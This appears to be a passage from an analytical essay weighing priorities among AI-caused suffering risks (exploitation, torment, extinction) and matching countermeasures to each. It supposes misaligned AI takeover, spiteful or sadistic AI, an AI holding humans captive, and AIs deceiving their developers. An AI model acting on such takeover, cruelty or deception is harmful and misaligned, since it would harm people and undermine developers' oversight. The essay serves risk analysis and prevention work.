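The same effort removes a larger fraction of the risk of torment than of other risks, because few people have worked on preventing torment and it may be easier to avoid. DiGiovanni argues that preventing s-risks from AI may require solving only parts of the AI control problem, such as roughly steering an AI's preferences.

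On these figures, exploitation comes first and torment second. Torment would come first if its severity were above 100 instead of 10, or if its probability were above 0.1%. Someone who gives the worst suffering absolute priority might put torment first whatever its probability. But among a trillion exploited minds, some would probably suffer just as badly, so even that person would have to estimate how many would.

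Preventing extinction comes first only if the probability of exploitation is below about 1 in 125 million and that of torment is below about 1 in 1.25 billion. These thresholds assume that digital minds can suffer. If they can't, the victims would be people already alive. Suppose an AI might force 100 million people to work for five years at a severity of 0.5, or torment a million people for 50 years at a severity of 10. With the other figures unchanged, the effort would prevent 25 years of suffering from exploitation and 5 from torment, compared with 8,000 from extinction.

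A person would have to be extremely confident that digital minds can't suffer to give exploitation a lower priority on those grounds. Even a one-in-a-million chance that they can suffer would make exploitation a slightly higher priority.

The three columns also overlap. An AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards and might create a trillion suffering workers, but the extinction column includes only the suffering of the people who die.

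### The case for preferring indifferent AI to malicious AI

If AI systems are misaligned, the Center on Long-Term Risk would prefer them to be indifferent rather than malicious, to stay on Earth rather than settle space, and to be willing to cooperate. In the table, deliberate torment causes 25 million times as much suffering as extinction. So even someone who thought a takeover was inevitable would have a strong reason to influence what kind of AI took over.

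The case for this preference is clearest when the choice is between an AI with no use for minds that can feel and one that wants them to suffer. It is less clear in other cases, because a spiteful AI might be satisfied with killing people, which would make it no worse for them than an indifferent one, and an AI that is indifferent to humans could still have a use for digital minds that suffer.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's main concern is suffering that an agent creates deliberately. Its experiments used to focus on conflict between AI systems, but it now gives more attention to sadism, spite and punitiveness outside conflict. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes unpublished work on whether a model trained on zero-sum games becomes spiteful in general.

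Sadists are rare, but DiGiovanni points out that many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires, and that this attitude appears throughout history. It may therefore last into the far future unless people argue against it. A ruler who would never hurt an innocent person might still use a powerful AI to punish enemies without end.

### The case for putting incidental suffering first

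*P(s-risks to contemporary humans)*, an online post about what AI might do to people alive today, suggests that an AI is perhaps more likely to cause suffering for instrumental reasons than out of spite. Simulations that contain suffering minds could be useful to AI systems with many different goals, whereas spite requires a particular kind of goal.

The post also gives reasons to expect this suffering to be less severe. The AI would cause only as much suffering as its goal required, and computing power spent on simulations could not be used for anything else. But an AI with an easy goal would have more resources to spare. In an example the post takes from Gloor, an AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip could devote nearly everything it controls to research and precautions.

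The treatment of animals supports the view that incidental suffering is larger in total, since deliberate cruelty probably accounts for a tiny share of farm animals' suffering. But this is weak evidence of how bad deliberate cruelty could get. Unlike an abusive slaughterhouse worker, a cruel superintelligence could design its victims to suffer and keep them alive for as long as it existed.

Incidental suffering is therefore the higher priority unless the greater severity of deliberate suffering outweighs its lower probability. That depends on how much worse torment is than ordinary misery. Nobody can reliably measure this, and people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about it.

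### Whether preventing takeover is enough

A third position is that we should concentrate on preventing AI takeover, since a misaligned AI that never gains power can't exterminate, exploit or torment anyone on a large scale. A contributor to the online discussion *How likely are s-risks* describes worries about extinction and about s-risks as perspectives on the same main problem, how to align the first generally intelligent AI systems.

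80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers that do good, guesses that s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, which is partly why it says it focuses more on extinction. It also thinks fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks, so the guess rests on little research. If the field is that small, one more person might make an unusually large difference.

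But an obedient AI can still cause great suffering if the wrong person gives the orders. The same contributor is particularly worried about a sadist controlling an obedient superintelligence. Less malicious owners could do harm too. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that AI aligned with flawed values might expand factory farming or spread wild animals to new places. DiGiovanni also warns of a near miss and concludes that alignment work is unlikely to reduce s-risks robustly.

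Interest in dangers other than extinction seems to be growing. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes this shift among longtermists, who give great weight to how present actions affect the far future. Possible reasons include more promising results in alignment, the speed of AI progress and worries about how the US is governed. Hutchinson is unsure how much to read into the shift, because it could also have social causes.

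Preventing takeover would probably remove the largest source of danger from AI. Someone focused on suffering would still have to ask who controls the AI afterwards and what they care about.

### Matching measures to motives

Some measures reduce the chance of all three outcomes, while others work against only one motive.

| Measure | What it mainly addresses | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
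| Alignment research | All three outcomes | It could produce a near miss, or an obedient AI for a cruel ruler |
| Slower development | All three outcomes | Careful developers could fall behind careless ones |
| Rules for digital minds | Instrumental use | People who value digital minds might create more of them |
| Concern for animals | Instrumental use | An AI might spread animals without making their lives good |
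| Work on model traits | Cruelty and spite | Training could hide a trait without removing it |
| Work on bargaining | Threats | Less destructive conflict could encourage larger demands |

Slower development helps partly because developers in a race have a reason to skip precautions against rare disasters. DiGiovanni notes that such precautions do not improve a system's average performance on useful tasks.

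*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a 2026 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives another reason for delay. A misaligned AI that could only just defeat humanity would have to fight a long war, and might need people as workers because it couldn't yet build machines to replace them. A much stronger AI could kill everyone quickly. The post concludes that if alignment is going to fail, it is better for it to fail later, when AI is more capable. It concedes that a weak AI's failed rebellion might warn people in time to prevent something worse.

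Suppose a takeover by the weaker AI would cause 10 units of suffering and one by the stronger AI would cause 4. Delay then reduces expected suffering only if it makes a takeover less than 2.5 times as likely. If nobody used the extra time well, a takeover could easily become more than 2.5 times as likely. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that AI systems that are better at reasoning in ways people can't see are more likely to deceive their developers and work against them.

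The post is mostly about people, but it acknowledges that whatever a strong AI built to replace them might suffer too. If it did, the length of the war would hardly matter, because in the table six months of dying is a tiny fraction of a million years of exploitation. Gaining time for alignment research is therefore a better reason to slow down than the hope of a quicker death.

Rules for digital minds would target instrumental use. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a ban on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* recommends a milder rule that would make developers assess whether their systems cause suffering. Such rules would bind human companies, but a misaligned AI that had seized power could ignore them. They might still matter if they shaped the values people gave to AI before then.

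Animals have even less protection in AI policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, found that documents on AI governance systematically leave out animals' interests. The few that mention animals usually treat them as resources or as parts of an ecosystem. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* proposes testing existing policy ideas for their effect on suffering, and ranking problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance corresponds to expected suffering in the table, while tractability and neglectedness help determine d.

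To prevent cruelty and spite, researchers can try to stop malicious traits from emerging in training. The Center on Long-Term Risk led work on "inoculation prompting", in which developers explicitly ask for a bad behaviour while training the model on examples of it. The model then tends to learn to do it on request, and is less likely to become malicious in general. Better security at AI companies and limits on what any one executive can order would help stop cruel people from misusing AI.

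To counter threats, the Center is drafting policies that would make AI systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements, a family of bargaining methods that includes surrogate goals. It is also studying when trying to promote these methods might undermine them.

### Turning extinction into captivity

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) considers extinction and astronomical suffering together, partly because measures against one may make the other more likely. For example, an AI whose only rule was never to let humanity die out would need people to exist but would have no reason to care how they felt. It might keep them in cramped shelters and make sure they had children.

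If it kept eight billion people like this for a century at a severity of 0.1, they would endure the equivalent of 80 billion years of severe suffering. That is 20 times the figure in the extinction column, and the captivity might last far longer than a century. To be safe, the goal would have to include people's welfare and freedom as well as their survival. But the more fully developers describe what people value, the greater the danger from a near miss.

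*P(s-risks to contemporary humans)* raises a similar worry about alignment research, which could reduce the risk of extinction but increase the chance that people survive and suffer. That is a reason to check partial successes carefully.

### Tiny probabilities

One objection to this approach is that very large numbers can make almost any fear look urgent. Exploitation comes first in the table largely because it involves a trillion victims and lasts a million years. Anyone could put torment first by assuming it lasts hundreds or thousands of times longer.

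An example from *P(s-risks to contemporary humans)* shows how sensitive such calculations are to their assumptions. Bostrom estimates that the far future could contain 10^58 century-long simulated human lives. One formal way of assigning probabilities halves the probability of a scenario for every extra bit of information needed to describe it. If a scenario in which all those lives are miserable takes 200 bits to describe, its probability is about 6 × 10^−61, and the expected number of victims is 0.006. If it takes 190 bits, the expected number is about 6. Nobody can say how many bits it takes, so we can't use this method to decide whether to worry.

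The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-negligible* replies that s-risks could come about in many ways. Proof that digital minds are impossible, for example, would not remove the risks from industrial farming or oppressive governments. If ten independent routes each had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 1%. The Center adds that the mechanisms are familiar, though the scale would be new.

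This reply works if each route has a modest probability. Ten routes with a one-in-a-billion chance each add up to only one in 100 million. The routes are also less independent than they look, because many of the largest s-risks require digital minds that can suffer.

The post reports that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo informally put the chance of an AI that maximises the opposite of human values at 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. That is about 33 times the break-even point in Tomasik's calculation, and people insure their homes against less likely events. The guess may be badly wrong, but someone who accepted it could take the risk seriously without relying on astronomical numbers.

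### Forecasts too weak to act on

A second objection is that nobody can predict how present actions will affect suffering thousands of years from now. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Even an action that seems helpful could increase suffering.

DiGiovanni answers that some events in the near future could fix conditions for a very long time. If the first AI to defeat its rivals can lock in its goals, we only have to influence which goals it locks in, without foreseeing every later event. Another approach is to leave future people better able to prevent suffering when they know more. DiGiovanni acknowledges that it may still be hard to tell which lasting conditions are dangerous.

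Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk also study whether their own measures could make matters worse, and under what conditions they would be safe to use. Much of this work is not public, so outsiders can't judge how well it deals with the problem.

Uncertainty of this kind counts more against some measures than others. Preventing training from producing spiteful models relies on very few guesses, while a plan to reduce suffering in a distant galaxy by changing who wins an election relies on a long chain of them. Preventing spiteful models would also be worth doing even if it helped only people alive today.

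### How bad extinction is

The table counts the suffering of people who die but gives no weight to their deaths or to the future they lose. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sets out three rival views on these losses and distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct.

- On **equivalence views**, extinction is bad only because of what happens while people are going extinct, such as suffering and early death.
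- On **further-loss views**, being extinct is also bad, because it means losing future happiness, art, knowledge or unfinished projects.
- On **pro-extinctionist views**, being extinct is better than continuing to exist, although the process of getting there may be terrible.

Suppose an AI persuaded everyone to stop having children, using good arguments and no coercion, and humanity died out over 120 years. People who hold an equivalence view would have no objection, and most pro-extinctionists would be pleased. People who hold a further-loss view would consider it a tragedy. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held such a view, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". If the AI instead killed everyone violently, nearly everyone in all three groups would agree that the killing was terrible.

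Even on an equivalence view, the figures in the extinction column are too low, because most people think an early death harms the person who dies, even if it is painless. As Torres points out, people who knew that everyone was dying might also feel a despair that other disasters don't cause. But these two harms would have to make extinction more than a million times worse to put it ahead of exploitation.

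A further-loss view can change the order. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth over the next ten million years, for an average of 100 years each. Extinction would then mean losing 5 × 10^16 years of life. If one good year outweighs one year of severe suffering, extinction would come first, because a 20% chance of it is an expected loss of 10^16 years, ten times the figure for exploitation in the table.

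The result depends on the exchange rate, meaning the number of good years it takes to make up for one year of severe suffering. Someone who sets it above ten would still put exploitation first. With the 10^58 future people that some longtermists imagine, extinction would come first at almost any exchange rate, unless exploitation could grow on the same scale. People who already give suffering priority can therefore use the table as a guide, but it gives others no reason to adopt that view.

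### Why not welcome extinction

Very few people who hold suffering-focused views think anyone should bring about human extinction, though someone could conclude that it would be better for humanity to die out if the future might contain so much suffering. Torres finds that even among pro-extinctionists, almost none support killing. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if nobody existed, accepts extinction only if people choose it by not having children. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and argues for strong efforts to prevent extinction because of the suffering and death it would involve.

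Extinction caused by AI would also be a poor way to prevent suffering. Unlike a pandemic, an AI that killed everyone could go on to settle space and fill it with whatever minds it found useful, with no people left to object. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that policy should put preventing suffering first, but it still lists the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life among the dangers of misaligned AI.

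Moral uncertainty gives another reason for restraint. A person who is fairly sure that suffering matters most could be mistaken, and extinction would leave no chance to correct the mistake. Some longtermists therefore argue that preventing extinction should come before preventing s-risks. DiGiovanni replies that people would also lose control of the future in many outcomes that involve vast suffering, so preserving the chance to correct mistakes is a reason to prevent both. Moral uncertainty also supports reducing s-risks, since people who disagree about what makes life good mostly agree that severe suffering is bad.

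Finally, people with different values can do more by cooperating. DiGiovanni imagines one group lobbying against space exploration to prevent suffering, and another lobbying for it because they want to build a great civilisation. If they cancel each other out, both have wasted their money. They could instead agree to support exploration only with strong protections for any minds it creates. A group that seemed to welcome extinction would lose such allies and give everyone else a reason to oppose its work on suffering. DiGiovanni also warns that people who rely on their own flawed predictions and try to minimise suffering by any means may do more harm than good.
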